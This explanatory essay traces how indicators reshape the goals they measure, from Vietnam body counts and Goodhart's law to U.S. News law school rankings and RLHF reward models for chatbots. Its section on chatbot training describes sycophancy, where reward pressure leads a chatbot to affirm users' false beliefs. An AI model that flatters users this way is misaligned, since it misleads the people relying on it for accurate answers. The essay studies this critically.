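# How indicators reshape the goals they measure, from university rankings to AI reward models

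## Measures, goals and whether one can make the other

An indicator is a score, rank or rating that stands for something harder to observe. Governments watch the unemployment rate to judge how an economy is doing, and schools set tests to find out what children have learned. An indicator matters because of what it stands for, and most research on indicators concerns how the two diverge. A less familiar possibility is that people start to judge by the number, and it becomes part of what they want.

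During the American war in Vietnam, early estimates of enemy casualties from both the South Vietnamese and American militaries were unverifiable and unbelievably large. Officials introduced a more cautious figure, the "body count", which covered only the enemy dead left on the battlefield. The military then used it to judge both the progress of the war and the performance of particular battalions. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who described this in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), thought that it created a new military goal, "that of having bodies to count", which supplemented or replaced older goals such as control of territory. He also used this to explain an officer's part in the My Lai massacre, a strong claim given that he called his evidence mostly anecdotal.

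An officer may pursue high body counts to please his superiors while privately thinking that wars are about territory. If he comes to think that a high body count makes a good day, he has changed his mind about what success is. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term "value capture" covers this kind of change in a person's reasoning. This raises the questions of whether an indicator can help create the goal that people use it to track and, if so, whether it still makes sense to say that the indicator has failed. Both questions now arise for AI, because companies train chatbots on scores that predict human approval, and people then read what the chatbots write.

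According to *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators*, an indicator in the technical sense is a set of statistics that serves as a proxy for something nobody can measure directly, though people often use the word for any data on social conditions. In this report, a proxy is an indicator that someone pursues, and the goal is whatever it was supposed to track. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) describe researchers who used a model to find the factors in health records that best predict a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies came near the top, though none of these makes sense as a risk factor. The records contained billing codes for stroke, which a patient gets only by seeing a doctor and having the right tests, so the model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care.

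A standard is what people count as good, as distinct from how good the thing is. An experiment in Texarkana shows why the difference matters. Outside contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to each pupil's gains on a test. They taught the children the answers to some of the test items. When this came out, they replied that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that one test, and they had done so. According to Campbell, most people thought this scandalous. The public's standard of a good education had not changed, even though the scores had risen. If parents and school boards had agreed that education is whatever the test rewards, the contractors would have been right by the new standard, and it would have been much harder to say what had gone wrong.

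### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known warning about indicators came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks increasingly adopted targets for the money supply as a manageable step towards their real objective of controlling inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

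Goodhart calls his law a "throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, in an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). He offers two reasons why it might hold. People under a rule have an incentive to adjust their behaviour when the rule changes, a point economists call the Lucas critique. The authorities also want to show that they have met their target, and may ignore manipulation that they notice.

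Goodhart (1992), in *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, reported general agreement that the link between money and income shifted in the 1970s mainly because of financial innovation rather than the targets themselves. Deregulation and competition had led banks to pay market rates of interest on more kinds of deposit. He also thought it impossible to divide the blame accurately. The founding case of Goodhart's law is therefore weaker evidence for the law than its fame suggests, but it is a very clear example of a goal that stayed the same when its measure was abandoned. Nobody in Goodhart's account came to want slow money growth for its own sake. The British Treasury had treated control of one broad measure of money as an almost infallible route to stable prices. It later asserted that such measures held no useful information at all, but price stability remained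 the objective.

Campbell reached a similar view by studying social programmes, which he stated as "pessimistic laws". The more people use an indicator to make social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Police clearance rates, the share of crimes police solve, show both effects. Officers could raise the rate by not recording complaints, which corrupted only the statistic. They could also let a burglar get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, which corrupted the justice process too.

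Campbell's closest example to a controlled comparison comes from Chicago, where people trusted the census figures more than the election results, even though elections had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had always had a reason to tamper with them, whereas until recently nobody had used the census for much.

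The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) about British universities, whose teaching, research and administration had come under increasing national scrutiny.

All these statements seem to assume a goal that stays where it is while the measure drifts away from it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn the assumption into an equation:

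M = G + ξ

M is the measure, G is the "true" goal, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. Choosing the options with the highest M means selecting partly for a high G and partly for a large error that raises M. The effect of heavy selection depends on how often extreme errors occur. If the errors follow a normal bell curve, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers fades, but extremely slowly. If very large errors are common enough, that correlation turns negative, and pushing M higher makes G worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with such heavy-tailed errors, selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995 between measure and goal to begin with. Hardly any social indicator could come near that.

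The equation treats G as a fixed property of each option, which using M cannot change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang relax this assumption in a small simulation, where an algorithm's recommendations affect its user's preferences, but the familiar wording of the law does not allow for this.

Campbell and Strathern both saw more than the one-line versions of their ideas convey. Campbell said that the body count gave soldiers a new goal, and Strathern wrote that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". But both describe the change as damage, and recognising damage requires some idea of the undamaged thing. Campbell could say that an indicator had corrupted the soldiers' goals because he himself still judged by the older ones.

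### Why sociologists began to study public numbers

For a long time sociologists used statistics without asking much about where the authority of statistics came from. Espeland and Stevens were still complaining of this in 2008, but a decade later *The Sociology of Quantification* (Berman and Hirschman 2018) reported that it had clearly changed. Much of the early work came from historians. *Trust in Numbers* (Porter 2020, first published in 1995) attributes the prestige of quantitative methods to outside pressure on the people who use them, rather than to other fields copying their success in natural science, which is the usual explanation. Officials whom the public distrusts can't settle matters privately and expect people to accept their judgement, as a secure elite can, so they need something more impersonal, such as a calculation, which can seem free of personal opinion. On this view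 an indicator may spread because it protects the person who uses it, whether or not it measures the goal well.

Auditing brought the same concern into ordinary workplaces. Mennicken and Espeland (2019) recount in *What's New with Numbers* that, from the 1970s, a group of scholars around Anthony Hopwood in Britain disputed the idea that accounting is purely technical. Michael Power followed in 1997 with *The Audit Society*, which described an "audit explosion", the spread of formal evaluation and of attempts to make elusive things such as quality auditable. Inspectors cannot check quality until somebody has defined it by something that leaves a record, and the people they inspect are then held to that definition. Espeland went on to study law school rankings with Michael Sauder for much this reason. Numbers can also change people when nobody has set a target. Mennicken and Espeland point to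 Alfred Kinsey's 1948 survey, which reported that 10% of the white American men it covered had been more or less exclusively homosexual for at least three years. The figures helped to make gay people visible as a minority that could organise politically.

### How human choices train a chatbot

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to anything a person might ask, so AI developers ask raters to pick the better of two answers to a prompt. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number predicting how well people will like the answer. Sociologists would call this commensuration, because it puts accuracy, tone, length and tact on one scale.

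Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual mathematics, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, the predicted probability that a rater will prefer A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose that A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the probability that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the difference counts, so no score on the scale means "good enough". To fit the model, developers adjust it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If raters keep preferring B, B's score rises relative to A's. The truth of an answer affects its score only to the extent that it affected the raters' choices.

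Developers then use the reward model to train the chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot's answers move away from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training pressure, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

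To see the effect of this pressure, suppose the original chatbot gives each of the two answers above half the time. With β at 1, the trained chatbot gives answer A 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters predicted to prefer it. With β at 3, it gives A about 95% of the time, even though roughly a quarter of raters would not prefer it.

Raters' mistakes affect training through the same arithmetic. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. They prove that light training pressure increases sycophancy whenever answers that agree with the false belief earn more reward, on average, than answers that correct it. Such gaps in reward were common in their experiments. When a program can check the answers, by running tests on code or verifying a proof, a reward that favours wrong answers is badly specified. A reward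 model that favours agreement, however, may accurately reflect what the raters chose. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the goal was a true answer or an answer that people prefer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The score need not be used in training, though developers can still aim to raise it. Somebody has to choose the rule, and Thomas and Uminsky list some of the decisions involved, such as whether to give partial credit and whether many middling mistakes are worse than one rare large one. They also describe automatic essay graders, in use in at least 22 American states when they wrote, whose scoring rules were very poor. The graders scored essays mainly on things like sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, and gave high marks to computer-generated gibberish with enough sophisticated words in it. Anyone who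 read those essays could tell they were bad, because readers had not learned what good writing is from the graders' scores.

Chatbot readers may not stay so independent. They also supply later ratings, either by pressing a thumbs-up button or by comparing answers for pay after years of reading what chatbots write. This could create a loop. If reading chatbot answers has changed their idea of a good answer, the next reward model will learn the changed standard from their choices. That model will then be used to train the next chatbot, whose answers they will also read. Every reward model in the loop could predict its raters' choices very well, even as the standard behind those choices changed.

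## How gaming, reactivity, self-fulfilling prophecy and performativity differ

A score can rise because what it measures has changed, because the judges have changed, or because someone has learned how to please the judges. Suppose a company regularly asks its chatbot how to treat a sprained ankle and pays a panel of readers to score the answer out of 100. The readers want sound, clear advice. If they give the answer 60 in January and 80 in June, there are at least four possible explanations for the rise.

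The company's staff may have noticed that readers tend to think longer answers are sounder, and padded the answer with some sympathy and a few headings without changing the advice. Or they may have improved the answer by correcting a mistake about when to see a doctor.

The rise could also have started with an error by the readers, who gave 80 to an answer that was worth only 60 by their own standard. Investors saw the mark and put money into the chatbot, the company spent it on doctors to check the chatbot's medical answers, and a year later the answers deserved 80. Finally, the mark may have risen without any change in the answer, because the readers had spent the spring using chatbots and had come to think that good advice sounds like a chatbot's answers.

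Gaming, reactivity, self-fulfilling prophecy and performativity are the usual names for what happens in these stories. The names come from different fields and overlap, so they do not match the stories one to one.

### Changing because someone is measuring

Donald Campbell, who later warned about corrupted indicators, first worried about measurement because it can spoil experiments. He published a paper on the problem in 1957 and reused much of it in a longer guide, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. In it, Campbell and Stanley (1963) call a measure reactive when the process of measuring is "a stimulus to change rather than a passive record of behavior". In a trial of a weight-loss therapy, for instance, the initial weigh-in alone may prompt some people to eat less, even if the therapy does nothing. A microphone on the desk can change how a group talks. People new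 to intelligence tests can gain three to five points on average the second time, without any feedback on their first results.

Campbell and Stanley expected people to react more strongly to measures that are new to them and that motivate them, and a newly published ranking fits that description fairly well. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, has since described increasingly strong evidence that measuring people can affect their thoughts, feelings and behaviour. It described the evidence as compelling for emotional reactions when people answer questions about an illness that matters to them personally.

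Gaming is one form of reactivity, and honest improvement is another. A dieter who eats less after a weigh-in loses weight, while one who wears lighter clothes to the next weigh-in changes only the reading. A company that pads its answer and one that corrects it may likewise both be responding to the same mark of 60. Michelson (2023), in *Reflexive Measurement*, makes the same distinction between measurements that alter the thing they measure and measurements that alter only the data. People who lie to a pollster change the data but not their opinions.

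Michelson also thinks that people react to research only if they are at least dimly aware that someone is studying them. He imagines a researcher counting cars at a junction who keeps stepping on the cable that powers the stoplight. The researcher changes the traffic, but the drivers are not reacting to the research. Training a chatbot on a reward model looks more like this case, because it can make padded answers more common whether or not anything in the chatbot registers the scoring. Michelson deliberately leaves the definition of an agent vague to avoid ruling out odd cases such as thermostats, so his account does not settle whether a chatbot could react in his sense. The company's staff can react in that sense, and they may see that padding is rewarded and decide to leave it in.

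### Beliefs that come true

The sociologist Merton (1948) introduced the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with a story about a bank. In 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank can't pay its depositors, and they queue to take out their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so this one fails. The belief was false at first, but the behaviour it prompted made it true. Merton thought this was peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. He called the opposite a "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that proves false because of how people respond to it.

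Merton mainly wanted to explain racial discrimination. White trade unionists in America kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of the excluded workers were unemployed and took jobs with employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to prove the unionists right. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers.

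Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds a condition that Merton only implied. At least some of the people involved must mistakenly think that the belief only reflects existing facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so Biggs counts it as a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. As a test, he proposes asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome.

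The mistaken mark of 80 meets both conditions if the investors thought the readers had spotted a good chatbot, and if they would have invested elsewhere after a mark of 60. A year later, the readers could cite the doctors' work as proof that they had been right all along. But nobody has changed their mind about what good advice is, just as Merton's depositors never changed their minds about what makes a bank sound.

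Biggs reviews experiments in which researchers picked pupils at random and told their teachers that these pupils had unusual potential. When the researchers did this at the start of the school year, the chosen pupils later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests than the other pupils, and 63% of them scored above the other group's median. Outside experiments, though, teachers' expectations mostly match pupils' earlier results, so there is usually little false belief that could become self-fulfilling.

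Even Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a run that destroys a solvent bank, looks weak. Economic historians studied American banks of the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, and found that the banks that failed had already differed from the ones that survived. Biggs sees little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks.

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested the effect of a false indicator on a website where people could listen to songs by real bands and download them. The site showed how many times each song had already been downloaded. Partway through, the researchers secretly inverted the ranking, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. The "worst" songs then became more popular and the "best" less so, but over time the very best songs climbed back up. The false ranking swayed listeners for a while but did not completely override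 their own judgment of the songs.

### From promises to markets

The Oxford philosopher of language J. L. Austin coined the word "performative", which he called "a new and ugly word" (quoted in Brisset, *The Future of Performativity*). Austin noticed that some sentences, such as "the door is open", report a fact and are true or false, while others carry out an act. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes a bet by saying it. Such an utterance cannot be false, but it can misfire. A wedding guest who says "I now pronounce you man and wife" has not married anybody, because the guest lacks the authority.

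Austin then gave up the contrast, because even plain statements are acts. Saying that the door is open, for example, also informs or reminds somebody. He instead distinguished several things that a speaker does with the same words. The locutionary act is saying something with a meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, as recognised by convention, such as threatening. The perlocutionary act is bringing about further effects by saying it, such as alarm. In the right circumstances, saying "I'll shoot you" is a threat even if the listener is brave and feels no alarm.

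In the 1990s the sociologist Michel Callon applied the term to economics. He argued that economists help to build the markets they write about, and he called a discourse performative if it "contributes to the construction of the reality that it describes". Two pages later he wrote that all science is performative. In *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*, Ortmann points out that the two claims conflict, because astronomers' theories do not help to create the stars they describe.

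Another sociologist, Donald MacKenzie, tried to clarify this in 2006 by dividing performativity into kinds. It is generic when people in the economy use some piece of economics, such as a model or a data set, and effective when that use makes a difference to the economy. It is Barnesian, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when the use makes the economy more like the model. MacKenzie calls it counterperformativity when the use makes the economy less like the model. His best-known Barnesian example is a formula for pricing options that traders adopted in the 1970s.

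The same labels apply to the ankle answer. If the company's managers discuss the mark in meetings, the performativity is generic, and if they do anything differently as a result, it is effective. The money from investors makes it Barnesian, because it brings the answers closer to what the mark of 80 implied. If the managers had instead decided that an answer marked 80 needed no more attention and moved its staff to another product, the answer would have gone out of date and the mark would have been counterperformative.

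Ortmann doubts that MacKenzie's first two kinds are distinct. Traders are part of a market, so if they start using a different model, the market has already changed to some extent. Similarly, managers who spend their meetings on marks have already changed how they run the company, even if they don't change the answer.

Barnesian performativity differs from the self-fulfilling prophecy when people change the world on purpose, although Biggs treats the two as the same thing. Economists who design auctions write rules under which self-interested bidders should produce a good result, and then get a government to adopt them. As van Basshuysen (2023) points out in *Austinian model evaluation*, these economists want the real auction to resemble the model. If everyone understands this, nobody is under the illusion that Biggs requires for a self-fulfilling prophecy. Counterperformativity can also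 be welcome. For example, a frightening epidemic forecast may persuade people to keep their distance, so that the worst never happens.

### Causing a change and counting as one

In *Performativity*, the philosopher Mäki (2013) thinks that the sociologists misuse Austin's term. In the right circumstances, saying "I promise" is itself the promise rather than a cause of it, a relation Mäki calls constitution. No economic theory constitutes a market in this way. In his view, people shape the economy, and theories influence it only through them. Somebody has to learn the theory, believe it, persuade colleagues, do the calculations and trade on the results, and any of these steps can fail. Mäki adds that engineers use physics to build bridges, but it would make little sense to say that physics performs bridges.

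He also notes that Barnesian performativity is a matter of degree, since it requires only that the market move closer to the model. By contrast, someone who promises to pay 100 euros tomorrow has made a complete promise of exactly that amount.

Mäki accepts that markets are full of constitutive acts, in which saying something makes it so. A trader who answers an offer with "done", for example, has made a deal. But Mäki objects that if researchers call the whole process "performativity", they can no longer pick out these acts within a long causal chain.

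His objection applies to most of what indicators do. When a magazine prints a list with one law school at the top, that school is ranked first without anyone there doing anything, because being ranked first just means having that place on the list. If the dean then rewrites the admissions policy to stay there, the ranking has had an effect, which depended on what the dean believed and wanted. Similarly, an answer scores 80 simply because the panel gives it 80, while the padding, the corrections and the hiring of doctors were things people did because of marks.

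Some scores do establish a further fact, because a rule links the two. If the pass mark in a driving theory test is 43, a learner who gets 43 has passed. No such rule makes an answer good when a panel gives it 80. Ortmann draws a similar contrast with banks. An economist who calls a bank unstable may start a run on it, but only if depositors believe the economist and act. An official with the right legal powers could make the bank legally insolvent by declaring it so.

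Several writers have defended the sociologists' use of "performativity". The philosopher Francesco Guala, whose argument Brisset sets out, holds that a promise is only a set of actions and expectations about what people will do. Saying "I promise" causes those expectations, so on this view the relation Mäki calls constitution consists of causal relations.

Brisset is not fully persuaded, and would still separate the effects that a convention requires from those that merely happen. At a wedding, someone who says "I do" becomes legally tied to another person, and without that tie no marriage has taken place. The couple's friends may also be horrified, but the marriage doesn't depend on their reaction. Brisset adds that the boundary between the two kinds of effect moves over time, so an effect that once surprised people can become one they take for granted.

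Peled (2020), in *Restoring constitution*, thinks that accepting Mäki's critique would reduce performativity to a marginal topic in the study of economics. Peled responds by keeping the concept of constitution and giving a better account of it, which draws on the philosopher Brian Epstein's theory of how constitution works in social groups and leads to a new definition of performativity. Ortmann reads Peled and Guala as both arguing that constitution in Mäki's sense requires certain causal relations.

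That may well be true, but the objection remains. Weddings and bridges both need causes to work, but only a marriage can be made by saying the right words in front of a registrar. Mäki could accept everything Guala says about expectations and still want to know which effects of a theory or a score hold by convention.

Brisset's moving boundary matters more for indicators. In January nobody on the panel thought that headings were part of what makes advice good. Suppose the readers then saw hundreds of chatbot answers with headings, because the company had picked the style that scored well, and came to judge advice partly by whether it had them. The marks helped cause this change of standard through a long chain of training, publishing and reading, which fits Mäki's description well. But once the readers have the new standard, having headings is part of what makes an answer count as good for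 them, and nothing further has to happen to the answer. An indicator can therefore help cause a convention under which its high scorers count as good, even though no single score makes anything good.

### What a mark of 80 refers to

Ortmann agrees with Mäki that the sociologists left the meaning of "performativity" unclear, but thinks that Mäki misreads Austin too. Austin dropped the contrast between describing and doing, and his later scheme covers both the act performed in making an utterance and the effects that follow from it. Callon and MacKenzie can be read as studying those effects. Ortmann therefore sorts performativity by what happens to the referent, the thing a statement or model is about.

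A statement is generically performative if it has any effect on the world. When astronomers announced that Pluto was not a planet, they changed people's behavior but not Pluto. A statement is reflexively performative if it affects its own referent in a way that bears on how true or accurate the statement is, as "The bank is unstable" does when it starts a run. It is constitutively performative if it creates its own referent, as "I resign" does when an employee says it to the right person. Each kind is a special case of the one before. Ortmann describes them as differing in their degree of referent malleability, which is absent for Pluto, partial for the bank and complete for the resignation.

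The "looping effects" that the philosopher Ian Hacking described in the 1990s belong with the reflexive kind. People who learn how experts classify them may change in response, and the experts then have to revise the classification. Looping effects go further than Merton's prophecy because the description changes as well as the thing described. Some philosophers have found similar feedback where the thing classified cannot understand its label. Ortmann cites Muhammad Ali Khalidi, who argued that human ideas about which wolves were tame affected how wolves evolved, and so helped to produce the dog. If Khalidi is right, Merton was wrong to think that only human affairs work this way. The possible loop between reward models and chatbot readers would be a looping effect in Hacking's sense, since the scoring would change along with the people.

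On Ortmann's account, nobody can tell which kind of performativity they are looking at until they have said what the referent is. If the ankle answer's mark of 80 is about how sound the medical advice is, then the doctors paid for with the investors' money changed the referent and made the mark true. The readers' new taste did not change the referent, because advice about a sprained ankle is sound or unsound whatever readers like, just as a doctor who says that exercise prolongs life is right or wrong whatever the patient does. On this reading, a mark that went up only because of the new taste is an error.

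But the mark might measure how well the answer meets readers' current standard. In that case, the change in taste makes 80 accurate for an answer that used to merit 60. The marks have been reflexively performative if the company's high-scoring answers helped to form that taste, but they merely reflect it if readers picked it up elsewhere, such as from a fashion in magazines.

### Telling the four stories apart

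| What happened | The score | The answer | The readers' standard | Closest name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company padded the answer | Rose from 60 to 80 | Longer but no better | Same | Gaming, which is a form of reactivity |
| The company corrected the answer | Rose from 60 to 80 | Better | Same | Reactivity, if the marking prompted the correction |
| A mistaken mark brought in money | Rose from 60 to 80 in error, then became deserved | No better at first, better a year later | Same | Self-fulfilling prophecy, or Barnesian performativity |
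| Readers came to prefer the style | Rose from 60 to 80 | Identical | Changed | Reflexive performativity, if the score is about readers' approval and helped to change it |

Campbell and Stanley warn in their guide that people who grade essays before and after a course may grade differently the second time. They suggest mixing the two sets so that the graders don't know which essays came first. The company could do this with its January and June answers. If the readers give the January answer 60 again, their standard has probably held steady. If they give it 80, their standard has probably moved, although tiredness or practice can also change how people mark. To find out whether chatbots moved it, the company would need to compare readers who had used them all spring with similar readers who had not. Random assignment would make the comparison much stronger, because people who choose to use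 chatbots may already have liked their style.

Shuffling won't distinguish padding from improvement, because readers who mistake length for quality will prefer the June answer either way. The company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the panel's impressions. Doctors could check the advice, or researchers could test whether people who follow the June answer recover better than those who follow the January one.

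The story about investors is harder to establish, because a good chatbot would also have earned a high mark and gone on to give good answers. Van Basshuysen describes a similar case in which a government pays people to get vaccinated and uptake reaches the level its modellers predicted. The prediction was correct, but people might have got vaccinated anyway to protect their families, in which case the policy changed nothing. To show that the mark of 80 was self-fulfilling, someone would have to show that the answer did not merit it in June and that the chatbot would not have improved without the mark.

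Biggs describes how medical researchers measure how much a patient's belief in being treated contributes to pain relief. They give some patients a painkiller openly and others the same drug through a drip without telling them, then compare the two groups' pain. Someone who scores many chatbots could likewise publish the scores of some, chosen at random, and keep the rest secret. If the chatbots with secret scores improve just as much, publishing made no difference. When an experiment isn't possible, researchers can use records over time. In Michigan schools, they tested whether teachers' expectations predicted pupils' later results after allowing for the pupils' earlier results.

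Padding can also come first and a changed standard later. Readers may at first mistake a long, warm answer for a sound one, and later come to want length and warmth for their own sake. Biggs suggests asking whether people would act differently if they understood what was going on. The company could test this by showing readers the January and June answers side by side and explaining that the advice is identical. Readers who had mistaken length for soundness should then lower their mark, while those who now think good advice ought to be long and warm would have no reason to.

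## How rankings changed what counts as a good law school

The magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked American law schools every year since 1990, and many of the people who run the schools have described how the rankings changed their work. In the mid-2000s, reputation made up 40% of a school's score, based on surveys of law professors, lawyers and judges. Selectivity made up 25%, based mainly on students' undergraduate grades and their scores on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Placement, meaning graduates' success in finding jobs and passing the bar exam, made up 20%, and faculty resources made up 15%.

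*Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) studied how this ranking affected law schools, drawing on 136 interviews with administrators and professors from 70 of the roughly 190 accredited schools. It concluded that the ranking changed the schools through two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration.

### How a rank can come true

Espeland and Sauder describe four ways a ranking can become self-fulfilling. One is that outsiders, especially applicants, act on very small differences. When two elite schools in the study swapped places in the ranking, students admitted to both switched their preference too, though the teaching at either school had probably not changed much in the meantime.

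The differences behind such swaps can be tiny. In *The Interplay Between Law School Rankings, Reputations, and Resource Allocation*, Jeffrey Stake (2006) looked at the scores that U.S. News used to calculate its 2005 ranks. Any two schools between 39th and 102nd place had closer scores than the schools in first and sixth. A list of ranks hides this because every step looks the same size.

Rankings can also influence the reputation surveys used to produce them. U.S. News asks professors to rate every law school in the country, though most of them know little about most other schools. If they rely on what they remember of last year's ranking, the magazine ends up counting its own earlier results as new evidence. Stake calls this an echo effect.

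University administrators also used the rankings when deciding how much money to give their law schools. A school that gets more because it ranks highly can hire more professors and offer larger scholarships, so it may eventually deserve its rank.

Schools also changed themselves to fit the formula. Espeland and Sauder report on an "access" law school, one that exists largely to admit people whom other schools would turn away. Its leaders were tempted to raise its rank by rejecting applicants with low test scores, which meant abandoning that mission. If they did so, the school would become more like the magazine's idea of a good law school, and the ranking would describe it more accurately.

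Only this last change involves the school's goal, and even then its leaders might still judge law schools by their old standard. A dean may drop the mission only to protect the school's funding, just as an officer may chase body counts only to please his superiors.

### One scale for every school

Espeland and Sauder think that commensuration, which turns differences of kind into differences of amount, changes people by changing what they notice. A night school for working adults and a school that trains future professors do different jobs, and there was once little reason to compare them. On a single list, one is a certain number of places below the other.

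The scale also leaves out whatever does not fit on it. Stake cites two professors, Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck, who interviewed lawyers, judges, clients and others and identified 26 factors that matter for effective lawyering, including practical judgment, diligence and honesty. Test scores and grades are very poor measures of most of these factors. Stake argues that an admissions committee concerned about its school's ranking will prefer an applicant who partied through college and scored 163 on the LSAT to one who scored 161 after serving as a soldier and starting a business.

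Applicants can overlook their own reasons in the same way. Stake imagines an atheist who picks Pepperdine, a consciously religious school, over a law school in Indianapolis because Pepperdine has just entered the top 100. She might have a much worse time at Pepperdine. He grants that some applicants are bad at weighing many criteria at once and may choose better with a ranking.

A rank is also relative, so a school can fall without getting worse because others have risen. This gives people at every school, even people who think the formula is silly, a reason to watch what other schools do.

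Commensuration differs from a self-fulfilling prophecy because it doesn't require anyone to believe anything false. An applicant may know exactly how U.S. News calculates its scores and still, after months of comparing schools by rank, lose any other way to compare them. Nguyen reads the study as evidence that students' values changed.

### Money, work and gaming

In one of the three kinds of effect Espeland and Sauder identify, schools moved resources towards whatever the ranking formula counted. They put money into scholarships for applicants with high LSAT scores, and into glossy brochures for the professors at other schools who would fill in the reputation survey.

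Rankings also changed the work of law school staff. Careers staff spent more time tracking down graduates to find out whether they had jobs, because graduates they couldn't reach might lower the school's employment figure. This left less time for advising students. Admissions officers were less free to take a chance on applicants with low scores and unusual histories.

The third effect was that schools gamed the rankings. Stake lists many of the tricks. A school could start a part-time programme and place its weaker applicants there, where their scores did not count at the time. It could also hire its own graduates, encourage people with no chance of admission to apply so that it could reject them, or make it hard for professors to take leave in the autumn.

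Stake also found signs of this pressure in admissions figures. Over seven years, the LSAT score at the 75th percentile of a school's entering class rose by an average of 0.22 points a year, while the 25th percentile score rose by 0.47. Schools had always accepted nearly everyone with very high scores, so they could do little to raise the upper figure, but they could raise the lower one by rejecting more applicants. Stake concedes that a larger pool of good applicants may explain some of the increase.

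Gaming a ranking can start a self-fulfilling prophecy. Stake and Alexeev (2015), in *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, describe a school that shrinks its entering class for one year, which raises its median LSAT score from 160 to 164. Its rank improves, and stronger students apply. The next year the school returns to its old size but keeps part of the gain because its applicants are stronger. The gain fades over time, but more slowly than if nobody had reacted to the rank.

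### Did reputations follow the ranking?

One dean told Espeland and Sauder that the ranking only recorded what everyone already knew. If so, it had little effect as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

There is some historical support for this dean's view. In 1914, the Austrian scholar Joseph Redlich divided American law schools into two classes and dismissed the lower one as having no scientific significance, according to the National Law Journal (2013). *Jockeying for position by law schools predated US News rankings*, in the ABA Journal, reports that three law professors later found little movement between the segments of the hierarchy since the 1920s. They also concluded that schools had competed for position long before U.S. News, sometimes in ways that people now blame on the magazine. But their finding about movement concerns broad segments, and a school could rise or fall a long way within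 its segment without contradicting it.

In 1998, Richard Schmalbeck tested more directly whether law schools' overall ranks affected their reputations among academics. He found that these reputations were stable and that rank had little or no effect on them. Stake and Alexeev think he had too little data to settle the question.

Stake's own test used the rankings from 1990 to 2004. Suppose professors rate a school tenth but U.S. News ranks it twentieth overall. If professors follow the magazine, the school's reputation rank should fall towards twentieth the next year. Stake found that reputations did move this way. For schools in the top 17 in 1990, the reputation rank closed about a fifth of the gap each year, so the school in this example would fall about two places. For other schools, it closed less than a twentieth of the gap.

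The effect was clear before 1997 but much smaller in later years, when Stake could not distinguish it from zero. He had predicted a decline because he expected reputations to gradually match ranks, leaving less room for change. That would explain smaller gaps between reputation and rank, but not why professors would close a smaller share of each gap. Perhaps professors had firm opinions of their own about the schools where gaps remained.

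Another possible explanation is that professors and U.S. News were both responding to real changes in the schools. Stake and Alexeev tried to rule this out with a larger dataset bought from the magazine and a statistical method better suited to figures that change slowly. They also checked whether professors were reacting to students' LSAT scores, which appear on the same page as the ranking. When they included the LSAT and the school's overall score, only the overall score predicted later reputation. When they replaced the overall score with the rank, neither the rank nor the LSAT predicted it, so the check weakens the objection but does not rule it out.

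The estimated effect of a school's overall score on its academic rating is modest. A rise of about 17 points in the overall score, which is a very large change, would raise the academic rating by 0.1 on a five-point scale within a year. A lasting rise of about six points would have the same effect over five years. For a school in the middle of the list, though, an extra 0.1 could be worth about five places.

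Stake and Alexeev found the effect mainly among schools that had never reached the top 40, perhaps because professors have firmer opinions about famous schools. This finding reverses Stake's earlier result, in which the top schools moved most. The two results could both be right if reputations at the top had settled before 1998, when the newer reputation data begin, but Stake and Alexeev warn that their method is unreliable for a group as small as the top schools.

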